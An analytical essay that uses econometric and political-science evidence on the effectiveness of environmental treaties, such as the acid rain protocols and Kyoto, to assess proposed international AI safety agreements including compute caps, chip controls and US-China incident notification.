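# What the measured effectiveness of environmental treaties predicts for AI safety agreements

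## Environmental treaties and the AI agreements now proposed

An environmental treaty is an agreement under international law in which states accept limits on something that damages a shared resource or crosses borders, such as gases that thin the ozone layer, sulphur that falls as acid rain in a neighbouring country, or oil that tankers flush into the sea. States have concluded hundreds of these treaties since the 1970s. Some changed what governments and companies did, while others had little effect. Since the 1990s, political scientists and economists have tried to measure how much the treaties changed behaviour.

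The measured results of environmental treaties have a new use, because researchers now propose international agreements on artificial intelligence with a similar basic bargain. Several states would hold back from a profitable activity on condition that the others do too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) compares unrestricted AI development to nuclear and biological weapons, because it might end in human extinction, and to pollution, because restraint could cost states economic gains in the short term. Most of the proposals borrow their institutions from nuclear arms control, so the environmental record covers only part of the comparison. That record is still useful because there are many environmental treaties, and they mostly restrict ordinary commercial activity by private firms.

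### The parts of an environmental regime

Political scientists use the word "regime" for a treaty together with its later protocols, bodies, rules and working practices. Many environmental regimes begin with a framework convention, in which states acknowledge a problem, promise to cooperate on research and exchange information, and set up the bodies that will continue the negotiation. A state that ratifies one usually takes on few burdensome duties.

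The costly duties are in protocols, which are further treaties under the same convention. A protocol typically names a substance, the size of the cut, the baseline year and the deadline. States ratify each protocol separately, so a government can belong to the convention without agreeing to the cuts. Britain and the United States joined the acid rain convention but did not ratify its first sulphur protocol.

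The conference of the parties is the regular meeting of all the states that have ratified the treaty. It reviews national reports, makes technical decisions and negotiates amendments. Between meetings, a permanent staff called the secretariat, which is often small, collects the reports and prepares the next session. It cannot order a state to do anything. Most regimes also have scientific panels, many have a committee to deal with states that fall behind on their duties, and a few have a fund.

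Four regimes supply much of the evidence.

The ozone regime dates from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states promised to cooperate on research into the ozone layer, which filters out ultraviolet light. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries agreed that by the end of the century they would halve their production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created a fund to cover developing countries' costs.

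The acid rain regime rests on the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which European states, the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada signed in Geneva in 1979. Its 1985 sulphur protocol required every party to cut its emissions, or the amount drifting across its borders, by 30 per cent from the 1980 level by 1993. The protocols of the 1990s instead set a separate ceiling for each country, based partly on how much acid the soils and lakes downwind could absorb.

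The climate regime began with the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries, which averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state writes its own pledge. It is legally required to submit the pledge, report on it and renew it, but not to meet it.

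Oil tankers once filled their empty cargo tanks with seawater for ballast, then pumped the oily water overboard. A 1954 convention limited these discharges. The MARPOL convention of 1973, revised in 1978, also required equipment, most importantly separate ballast tanks on large new tankers. MARPOL's rules are in annexes, which the parties amend through the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency.

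### Frontier AI and compute

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "Compute" is the computing power a developer uses to train or run such a system. Training compute is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, written as FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

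Regulators would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but developers often learn what a system can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Regulators took an interest in compute because the size of a training run is known in advance. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, 10²⁶ FLOP had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny, and a US executive order used it (President Trump revoked that order in January 2025). Belfield openly assumes that bigger training runs will continue to produce the most capable systems. Compute would be a much less useful basis for regulation if capability gains came from better algorithms instead, or if developers could spread a run across many scattered sites.

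### What states have agreed so far

No binding treaty limits the development of frontier AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit what anyone may train, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed to talk and to warn each other. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026. The proposal left out chip export controls. China's commerce ministry counts an exchange during that round of trade talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times,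 2026).

At the end of President Xi's state visit a few days later, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The White House called AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it, and promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing wrote "AI" and "in" November. Neither government explained the channel. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it, or what each side would tell the other.

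The US and China planned to take up specifics in November because time had been very short in September, according to a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to Chinese state television, cited this person in a commentary available on Wallstreetcn. *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue") says the two sides had to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if it fails to report. Bessent described a less demanding agenda in a speech on November 10, covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release.

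Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, but it is unclear whether the US-China AI dialogue itself convened. Reuters' account of the trip, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentioned no session. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described the next round as due in November. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed at their meeting that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that will work.

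The incident channel is hardly clearer. Two days before the summit, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026), and the reports from Shenzhen do not include these details either. Washington does not seem to want a much stronger agreement. At the summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The arrangement falls short of even a framework convention of the kind used in environmental regimes. It has a meeting and a promise to share information, but no treaty text, no secretariat and no published duty to report anything specific.

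The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump. No other state is a party. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by January 31, 2027. The accord could well change what those six companies do, but it gives China no assurance about them and places the US government under no obligation to any other government.

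### Four kinds of agreement

The proposals for going further fall into four main types, and they differ a good deal in what states would have to do.

The most restrictive of the proposed agreements is a cap on training compute. States would forbid anyone on their territory to train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. In the version Finke analyses, the NATO members and China sign, but some states with a smaller capacity to build frontier AI do not. For one calculation, Finke sets the limit at roughly the computing power that a single US data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. Governments would therefore have to stop their own leading companies from training models that those companies have the money, hardware and staff to train, and they would have to know about every large data centre within their borders. The US government would be restricting the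 companies that give the country its lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months.

A cap on compute would slow AI development without stopping it, because developers would keep improving their algorithms and training data. Finke expects the parties to raise the limit in steps, and recommends a fixed first period after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing it. Of the four types, this one looks most like the Montreal Protocol, because it limits a quantity that can be counted. But CFCs themselves caused the damage, whereas compute is only a proxy for the capabilities that people worry about, and better algorithms will make it a less reliable proxy each year.

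Under shared safety standards with inspection, companies could train systems of any size if they met certain conditions. Belfield first sketches these conditions as national law. A developer would notify its government before a frontier training run, submit a risk assessment, protect the finished model against theft, and give it to independent testers before release. Operators of the largest data centres would report how customers use them. An International AI Agency would then align the national rules and monitor whether states apply them. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Many governments would have to pass new laws, and all would have to let an outside body inspect privately owned data centres that hold commercial and, in some cases, military secrets. The section on verification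 discusses what inspectors could detect. Belfield expects the agency to grow slowly out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes, from joint testing of models to trial inspections, and thinks the process may take years or decades.

Agreements of the third type would control chips. Frontier training needs very large numbers of specialised processors, which few companies can make. Belfield counts between one and three firms in the world at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear export rules. Under Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", only countries in good standing with the International AI Agency could import the most advanced chips, and a registry would track each chip by a unique number.

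The United States already controls chip exports, but it does so to compete with China. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent defends the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models. To join a chip agreement like Belfield's, Washington would have to sell its best chips to any country that accepted and passed inspection, including China. China would presumably have to put its own growing chip industry under the same rules. This would nearly reverse both governments' present policies.

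Incident notification is the mildest of the four and the only one that governments have begun to set up. States took a similar step within six months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, when they adopted a convention that obliges them to report nuclear accidents whose fallout could reach other countries. For AI, a government would first have to require its developers to report incidents to it. It would then have to tell a rival quickly, even though the news may be embarrassing or may reveal how capable its systems are. No company would have to train a smaller model or delay a release. That probably explains why the United States and China could agree on a channel within a week of Bessent's proposal, and it is also a reason to expect little change in behaviour from the channel alone.

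Environmental regimes also tended to begin modestly. The first protocol with numerical cuts came two years after the framework convention on ozone, five years after the one on climate and six years after the one on acid rain. But agreeing to cuts is not the same as changing behaviour, and some of those protocols may only have recorded reductions that governments were going to make anyway. Anyone who uses the environmental record to design an AI agreement, or to argue that designing one is hopeless, first needs to know which features of the treaties, or of the problems behind them, led states to act differently than they otherwise would have. They also need to know whether those features would have the same effect when the restricted activity is frontier AI development.

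## What it means for a treaty to be effective

Before researchers could learn which treaties worked, they had to decide what to measure. *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (Young, 2011) distinguishes between outputs, outcomes and impacts. Outputs are the regulations and bodies that implement a treaty, outcomes are changes in what governments, companies and people do, and impacts are changes in the environmental problem itself. In the acid rain regime, a national law on power station emissions is an output. If power stations then release less sulphur, that is an outcome, and if fish can live in a lake again, that is an impact.

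Any of these can happen without the next. A government may pass the law and never enforce it. Power stations may cut their sulphur while the lake stays acid, because a neighbouring country emits as much as before or because the soil needs decades to recover. *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Helm and Sprinz, 2000) therefore used emissions to score the acid rain regime. Impacts matter most, but they often appear late and the data on them are poor. Emissions follow fairly directly from policy, and scientists know roughly how they affect the environment.

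### Compliance without effect

A state complies with a treaty when it does what the treaty requires, whatever its reasons. This makes compliance a poor guide to effectiveness. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the example of whaling. For most of their history, the international whaling agreements set total quotas at roughly the number of whales that the industry wanted to catch anyway. Compliance looked nearly perfect, and whalers changed almost nothing. (Evidence emerged later that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures.)

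A country can also comply with a treaty because its economy collapsed. The Kyoto Protocol measured emissions against 1990 levels, from before the Soviet economy fell apart. By the time Russia ratified the protocol, its emissions had already fallen enormously for unrelated reasons, as Meyer (2014) points out in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*. Russia could therefore comply without doing anything. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that nine of the 36 countries that fully participated emitted more than they had committed to. All nine still complied, because the protocol let them make up the difference with carbon units from elsewhere. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, suspect that compliance is often high because states wrote undemanding treaties.

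A rule can also change behaviour even when it is often broken. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet they probably drive more slowly than they would without one. In the 1990s, Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Raustiala reports that in the first months, the share of motorists going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent, though most of these drivers came from out of state. Los Angeles has violated the US ozone standard for decades, but the number of days in violation fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 in 1999.

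A regime may change behaviour even in a state that has refused its rule. Britain stayed out of the first sulphur protocol. Experts consulted by Helm and Sprinz thought that Britain would have cut its sulphur emissions by 29 per cent between 1980 and 1993 without the acid rain regime. It cut them by 35 per cent. They estimated that Bulgaria, which joined the protocol, would have made the required 30 per cent cut without the regime. It cut its emissions by 31 per cent. On these rough estimates, the regime added six percentage points to Britain's cut and one to Bulgaria's, although only Bulgaria was bound by the protocol.

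### The Oslo-Potsdam score

The best-known attempt to put a number on effectiveness came from researchers in Oslo and Potsdam. They needed two reference points. The no-regime counterfactual is the estimate of what states would have done had the regime not existed. The collective optimum is the outcome at which no party can gain further without another losing. The score is the share of the distance between them that the regime has covered:

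effectiveness = (actual performance − no-regime counterfactual) ÷ (collective optimum − no-regime counterfactual)

Suppose a group of countries would emit 100 units of a pollutant a year without a treaty and 40 at the optimum, and actually emits 70. The treaty has removed 30 of a possible 60 units, so it scores 0.5. Now suppose the researchers misjudged the counterfactual, and emissions would have fallen to 75 without the treaty because cleaner technology was already spreading. The treaty has then removed 5 of a possible 35 units, and its score drops to about 0.14. The score changes even though actual emissions are the same, because it depends on the estimate of what emissions would have been without the treaty.

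The score answers two questions at once. Arild Underdal, the political scientist who proposed the reference points in 1992, kept the questions apart: he compared actual performance with the counterfactual to see whether a regime mattered, and with the optimum to see whether it had solved the problem. Helm and Sprinz put both comparisons into one fraction. France shows what this does. It cut its sulphur by 66 per cent, more than double what the protocol required, and scores only 0.08, because it would have cut 65 per cent anyway and the optimum was 80. (The published inputs are rounded, so they do not give exactly 0.08.)

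Helm and Sprinz took both reference points from game theory. The counterfactual is a Nash equilibrium, in which each government does what is best for its own country given what the others do. Each government cuts pollution until the last tonne costs as much to remove as the harm it would do at home, ignoring the harm abroad. At the optimum, each government keeps cutting until the last tonne costs as much to remove as the harm it would do in all countries together.

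Nobody had usable figures for the harm, so Helm and Sprinz began with interviews. In ten countries, research teams asked at least one expert each from government, environmental groups and universities how much the country would have cut emissions on its own. Helm and Sprinz put the same question to a long-standing expert on the regime and averaged the answers where they differed. For countries without a team, including Bulgaria and France, they relied on that expert alone. They then used the answers to infer the harm. If a government would have stopped at a 30 per cent cut, the cost of cutting the last tonne indicates how much harm the government thought that tonne did. They calculated the optimum from these inferred harms, so a mistake in the interviews shifts both ends of the scale.

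### Young's objections and the replies

Oran Young, a leading scholar of international regimes, criticised both reference points in 2001. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal describe his objections and concede many of them in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003).

Young observed that a game can have several Nash equilibria, in which case the theory does not yield one number for the counterfactual. Hovi and colleagues agreed, and added that some games have infinitely many. Young also thought the equilibrium too bleak because it assumes that states would not coordinate without the regime, and so credits the regime with cooperation that would have happened anyway. Hovi and colleagues answered that the experts interviewed knew how far governments were already cooperating and could allow for it. Young's broadest complaint was that a model of bargaining governments omits population,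 economic growth and technology, which also drive pollution. Hovi and colleagues accepted this too, but replied that every theory in political science omits something and that Young had not offered a better one.

The score's defenders mainly argue that it can be useful without being accurate. If the counterfactual estimate is wrong by about the same amount before and after a regime's parties change its rules, researchers can still tell whether the regime became more effective. This argument is weaker for fast-moving technologies, where the error is unlikely to stay constant.

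Young called the collective optimum "an essentially contested concept". An economist would stop cutting emissions when removing another tonne would cost more than the damage it prevents, while an ecologist might cut until emissions no longer damage nature. Hovi and colleagues say the formula works with any such standard, but the choice affects the score. When Helm and Sprinz assumed that damage rises with the square of the excess acid, the optimal sulphur cut for Europe was 62 per cent and the regime scored 0.39. When they assumed that damage rises in a straight line, which they consider less realistic, the optimum was 76 per cent and the score 0.24. Using the treaty's own target as the optimum would avoid the argument, but governments seldom accept targets they cannot meet, so the score would again measure compliance.

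Young also worried that the score omits side effects and who bears the costs, so a regime could score well and do more harm than good overall. The score also omits what governments learn about a problem before they act on it.

Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, was not persuaded that a faulty measure is better than none. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution*, replied that their measure was imperfect rather than fundamentally flawed, and that most rival methods assess only whether a regime made a difference, not whether it solved the problem. In 2011 Young still described the Oslo-Potsdam formula as "conceptually attractive but hard to operationalize".

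The formula makes researchers state their counterfactual and their optimum so that others can dispute them, but a single score deserves much less trust. Hovi and colleagues suggest using the full range of expert estimates. If experts put the counterfactual in the worked example anywhere from 75 to 100, the result is a range of scores from 0.14 to 0.5.

### Scoring a cap on training compute

If the cap on training compute described earlier had been in force for five years, someone measuring its effectiveness would have to estimate how large the biggest training runs would have become without it.

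One way to estimate what would have happened without a treaty is to extend past growth. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's training compute grew about tenfold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 100,000. Growth of fourfold a year, which is also quite possible, would multiply it by about 1,000. These estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred, and neither accounts for shortages of chips, electricity or money. Governments might also have acted without a treaty, by tightening chip export controls or, after a serious accident, by limiting their own companies. Experts on a compute cap would have a harder task than the acid rain experts, who were looking back at familiar industries. They would have to imagine AI systems that nobody built and what companies would have done with them, including using them to speed up AI research.

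Actual performance is easier to measure, provided inspectors can find the large data centres. But compute becomes a poorer proxy for capability as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every year, a cap that everyone obeyed for five years would still allow as much progress as a 32-fold increase in compute.

The score also depends on the scale used to measure compute, a problem that did not arise for sulphur. Suppose the largest run would have used 1,000 units of compute without the cap, uses 10 under it, and would use 1 at the optimum. The formula gives 0.99. But capability has tended to rise with each tenfold increase in compute, so it may make more sense to count in powers of ten. The three quantities are then 3, 1 and 0, and the same cap scores 0.67.

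The optimum is even harder to estimate for AI. For acid rain, scientists could estimate critical loads, the amounts of acid that soils and lakes can take without significant harm, but nobody has an equivalent for training runs. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold only triggered extra scrutiny, and runs below it are not necessarily safe.

Without a critical load, the parties would need to estimate damage, and those estimates depend on politics. *The Effect of Global Environmental Regimes* (Sprinz and Helm, 1999) extended the measure to global problems such as climate change. In its model, each country's expected damage carries a political weight. Where politicians ignore a problem, the weight is zero, and the government will consider cuts only if they save money. If all the governments negotiating an AI cap gave catastrophe very little weight, their collective optimum would be close to what they would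 do without an agreement, and a trivial cap could score nearly 1.

Rivalry also makes it harder to identify a single collective optimum. If the United States and China cared only about which of them was ahead, every outcome would be a collective optimum, since neither could gain without the other losing. They share some interests, such as keeping control of their own systems, but Hovi and colleagues note that many problems have several optimal outcomes, in which case the parties need an extra rule to choose one. The United States would presumably favour a cap that preserved its lead, and China one that let it catch up first.

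The parties to an AI safety agreement would probably decide for themselves how to judge its effectiveness. Selin and Selin (2026), in *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement*, studied how the parties to seven treaties on ozone, climate, mercury and persistent organic pollutants judge their own results. The parties choose the indicators and consider whether the treaty caused the changes they see. Selin and Selin conclude that this evaluation is a political process, which states use to learn and to hold each other to account.

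### When the harm is a single catastrophe

Each tonne of sulphur adds to the damage, so a treaty that achieves half of the possible cut still does some good. A single catastrophe may instead depend on whether a threshold is crossed. Suppose the earlier numbers are units of training compute, with 100 used without a treaty, 70 under it and 40 at the optimum, which gives a score of 0.5. The treaty may have prevented nothing if systems become able to cause a catastrophe at 50 units, but it has kept everyone below the dangerous level if that happens at 80.

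Environmental researchers know about thresholds of this kind, and Hovi and colleagues think that thresholds, where they exist, may be the best choice of optimum. They say most natural scientists find thresholds by looking for a sharp bend in the data. That requires observations from both sides of the bend, and nobody could collect observations after human extinction.

An alternative is to score the risk. Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 10 per cent without the cap, 6 per cent with it and 2 per cent at the optimum. The cap again scores 0.5, but here the score clearly means that the cap removes half of the avoidable risk. All three inputs are opinions, whereas researchers could at least measure actual sulphur emissions. Ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the cap had reduced the risk, because such a decade was 90 per cent likely without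 the cap and 94 per cent likely with it.

The score also leaves out how large the risk was. A cap that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.6, with an optimum of 0.2, scores 0.5 too, although it removes only a tenth as much risk. And some people would reject any optimum that leaves a 2 per cent chance of extinction. Helm and Sprinz explain that complete protection is not always the right standard, using the example of a worldwide defence against asteroids, which would be good in principle but seems prohibitively expensive. Whether the same reasoning applies to AI depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is and how much economic growth one would give up to avoid it.

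A cap might also only delay the catastrophe. Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, argues that researchers should measure a regime over its whole period of operation, count what states lost by negotiating slowly, and include the effects on later periods. If a catastrophe would have come in the sixth year and the cap delays it to the eleventh, the cap will look completely successful in the tenth year. Over fifty years, it will have achieved only a five-year delay, unless developers used that time to learn how to build safer systems.

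Researchers would have a better chance of measuring outcomes, meaning whether companies trained smaller models than they otherwise would have. They could roughly estimate what companies would have done without the agreement from investment plans and chip orders made before the negotiations. That estimate could be biased, because a company that expected a cap would have reason to inflate its plans or to rush its largest training runs before the rules took effect.

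## Whether environmental treaties changed what states did

Helm and Sprinz estimated what would have happened without a treaty by asking experts what each government would have done on its own. Other economists have used countries that stayed outside the treaty as a comparison. Their estimates for the 1985 sulphur protocol range from no effect to a cut in emissions of more than a fifth. These estimates differ mostly because the economists adjusted differently for trends that began before the treaty and measured the effect from different years.

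### Comparing members with non-members

The simplest comparison of this kind is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a treaty's members cut their emissions from 100 to 70 while non-members cut theirs from 100 to 80. Members would probably have made some cuts without the treaty, so the researcher subtracts the non-members' cut of 20 from the members' cut of 30 and credits the treaty with the remaining 10.

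This comparison is only right if members would have followed the same path as non-members without the treaty, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. The assumption is doubtful for treaties because governments choose whether to join. A government whose emissions are already falling can promise a cut with little extra effort, and the comparison then mistakes that decline for an effect of the treaty. The comparison can also understate a treaty's effect. Helm and Sprinz's experts thought that Britain cut more sulphur because of a regime whose protocol it had refused to join. Counting Britain as unaffected would make that protocol look less effective than it was.

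Most of the early studies concerned the Helsinki Protocol. *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (Isaksen 2018) reviews them. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) followed 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. The countries that ratified the protocol cut their emissions a good deal, but the study could not distinguish any effect of the protocol itself from chance. Naughton (2010) came to the same conclusion with 16 countries.

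Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, had more data, covering 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They estimated that the Helsinki Protocol reduced sulphur emissions by about 3 per cent a year, or a little over a fifth in eight years, and that its successor, the Oslo Protocol of 1994, reduced them by about 4 per cent a year. They also created 1,000 placebo protocols with randomly assigned countries and years to see how large an "effect" chance alone could produce. This check matters because a country's emissions are similar from one year to the next, and standard formulas can overstate the certainty of the result by treating each year as independent evidence.

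Yet in the version they published in 2011, Aakvik and Tjøtta reported no significant effect for either protocol. Isaksen attributes this mainly to their controls for a linear or curved trend in each country's emissions. The 2007 version had already allowed each country its own rate of growth, so the trends may not explain why the two versions differ. Controlling for trends is a sensible response to the worry that members were already cutting emissions, but it can also hide the effect of a treaty that works gradually.

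Suppose non-members emit 100 units every year for thirty years. Members also emit 100 for the first ten years, then join a treaty and emit two units less each year until they reach 60. During the twenty treaty years, members emit on average 21 units less than non-members. Now suppose a researcher uses all thirty years of data to estimate the treaty's effect together with a separate straight-line trend for members. The trend slopes steeply downward and accounts for the decline, so the regression estimates that the treaty raised emissions by about 6 units.

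Isaksen used difference-in-differences to estimate the Helsinki Protocol's effect on emissions, with and without a separate linear trend for each country. Without the trends, members' emissions fell further than non-members' after 1980, but the comparison was unsound because the two groups were already diverging before then. Adding the trends removed almost all of the estimated effect. Changing the comparison countries made much less difference.

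### Synthetic controls

To avoid both problems, Isaksen used a method called synthetic control to build a separate comparison for each member. For France, say, the researcher weights the countries that did not ratify the protocol so that their average resembles France before the treaty. This synthetic France might be 50 per cent one country, 30 per cent another and 20 per cent a third. The weights then stay fixed. If the real France later pollutes less than the synthetic one, the gap is the estimated effect of the treaty.

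Isaksen matched countries mainly on the path of their emissions per head since 1970 and the level of those emissions in 1980, with a little weight on income and reliance on fossil fuels. Because the method needs a long record from before the treaty and many candidates for comparison, she used a database that estimates emissions worldwide from fuel use and industrial activity, rather than the figures that governments report under the acid rain convention. She left out Germany, the poorest fifth of countries, and those hit hard by the Soviet collapse. That left 12 members of the Helsinki Protocol and 51 candidates, of which the United States, Iceland, New Zealand and Britain contributed to the comparisons most often.

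Five years into the period, the members' sulphur emissions were below those of their synthetic counterparts by 23 per cent of what the members had emitted just before the period began. After ten years the gap was 22 per cent. Using that baseline makes the effect look smaller than it was. By 1993, members had cut their emissions by 49 per cent and their counterparts by 27 per cent, so members were emitting about 30 per cent less than their counterparts. On these figures, the members would have come within three points of the protocol's 30 per cent target without any protocol, so the target itself required little extra reduction.

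None of the 12 national results is statistically significant on its own. To test a result, Isaksen treated each comparison country as if it had joined the protocol, built a synthetic version of that country too, and ranked all the gaps between the real countries and their synthetic versions. France averaged 29 points below its synthetic version, the second-largest gap among members after the Netherlands, but four countries that had never ratified the protocol were even further below theirs.

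The 12 results are more convincing together. If the protocol had done nothing, the members' places in these rankings should average about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged 0.294, which would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred if the countries were independent. But neighbouring countries share fuel markets, and many share European law. When Isaksen allowed for this by drawing groups of imaginary members from neighbouring countries, the sulphur result was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

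### When to start counting

Isaksen's study period begins in 1980, so its fifth year is 1984. Governments signed the protocol in July 1985, after nearly all of the gap between the members and their counterparts had opened.

Isaksen gives two reasons for starting so early. The convention signed in November 1979 was mainly about sulphur, and the protocol later measured cuts from 1980, so a government that expected this had no reason to delay its cuts. When she starts instead in 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, the effect is small and no longer significant. A later start puts the early cuts into the "before" period, so the researcher then looks for comparison countries that had made similar cuts.

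If the early start is right, the result applies to the whole regime, from the convention onwards. But the comparison group included Britain, Iceland and the United States, which had also joined the convention. Isaksen repeated the analysis, excluding all parties to the convention from the comparison group. The average gap over the whole period grew from 18 points to 28, although an estimate less sensitive to countries with extreme values rose only from 17 to 19. One would expect such an increase if the convention had also changed behaviour in countries that stayed out of the protocol.

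Another possibility is that the cuts led to the ratifications. The 12 governments ratified between 1985 and 1990, when each already had some idea how far its emissions had fallen since 1980. Those close to the target could ratify without having to cut much more. Matching countries on what happened before 1980 cannot correct for this, and Isaksen acknowledges in a footnote that countries with falling emissions may have been more inclined to join.

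France is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that Isaksen's method credits the regime with cuts that had other causes. After the oil crisis of 1973, France built nuclear power stations that supplied about a quarter of its electricity in 1980 and about three quarters by 1990. The programme greatly reduced sulphur emissions, but it was not a response to acid rain in Scandinavia. The synthetic France had no comparable programme. Helm and Sprinz's expert, who knew French policy, credited the regime with one percentage point of France's cut, whereas Isaksen's method puts the gap between France and the synthetic France in 1993 at 37 points.

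The sulphur evidence therefore shows fairly well that future members of the protocol diverged from otherwise similar countries in the early 1980s, but less clearly that the regime was the reason. This problem affects Isaksen's results for the other two protocols less, because she starts counting only a year before governments signed.

### Nitrogen oxides and organic compounds

The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required states to return their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which come largely from vehicles and power stations, to the 1987 level by the end of 1994. The Geneva Protocol of 1991 covered volatile organic compounds, the vapours from petrol, paint and solvents that help form smog. Under its main option, states had to cut these emissions by 30 per cent by 1999. The table gives Isaksen's estimates for all three protocols, in percentage points of emissions just before the starting year, with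 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Protocol | Starting year | Gap after five years | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki (sulphur) | 1980 | 23 (11 to 27) | 22 (6 to 31) |
| Sofia (nitrogen oxides) | 1987 | 11 (6 to 19) | 18 (6 to 26) |
| Geneva (organic compounds) | 1990 | 15 (3 to 27) | 20 (10 to 28) |

On this estimate, the Sofia Protocol held back substantial growth in emissions, though it may look like the least demanding of the three because it asked only for a freeze. Members' emissions in 1994 were about where they had been in 1987, while those of their synthetic counterparts had risen by 20 per cent. Earlier, Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines (2005) used difference-in-differences on 23 European countries and also found an effect, with ratifying countries cutting emissions by about 2.1 percentage points a year more than the others.

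It is harder to say which agreement caused the changes. In 1988 the European Community passed a directive limiting emissions from large power plants, and in 1993 the European Union began to require catalytic converters in new cars. Isaksen treats both as plausible results of the protocol, because both followed the Sofia meeting and matched the protocol's text. She concedes that European governments might have adopted them anyway.

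The comparison countries are also less like the members than they were for sulphur. The synthetic controls for nitrogen oxides rely on Japan, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. When one of Isaksen's ten robustness checks drops pollution levels and fossil fuel use from the matching, the Sofia Protocol's average effect falls from 13 points to 8 and is no longer significant. For organic compounds, Japan makes up more than half of the synthetic control for ten of the 12 members, and 97 per cent of Denmark's. Without its two main comparison countries, the Geneva Protocol's average effect falls from 13 points to 9 but remains significant.

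Every robustness check for the three protocols points to lower emissions, and Isaksen (2020), the journal version under the same title, again concludes that each protocol reduced emissions well below the counterfactual level. The acid rain regime seems more likely to have had a moderate effect than none. The size of the effect is uncertain because the intervals in the table are wide and do not account for the doubts about timing and selection.

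### Kyoto

Three studies from 2012 to 2015 compared countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol with countries that did not, and estimated that the targets reduced carbon dioxide emissions by 7 to 10 per cent. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, think this result is spurious. Industrialised countries' emissions had been fairly stable for years before the protocol, while those of developing countries were rising. If those trends continued, a comparison that ignored them would attribute to the treaty a difference that would have arisen without it.

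Almer and Winkler built synthetic controls for 15 large Western countries with emissions targets under the Kyoto Protocol. They drew the controls first from countries without targets and then from individual US states, since the United States never ratified the protocol. They prefer the states, whose emissions had moved much more like Europe's. Developing countries have another drawback as controls. The protocol let industrialised countries meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts there, so it may have lowered emissions in the countries used to estimate what would have happened without it.

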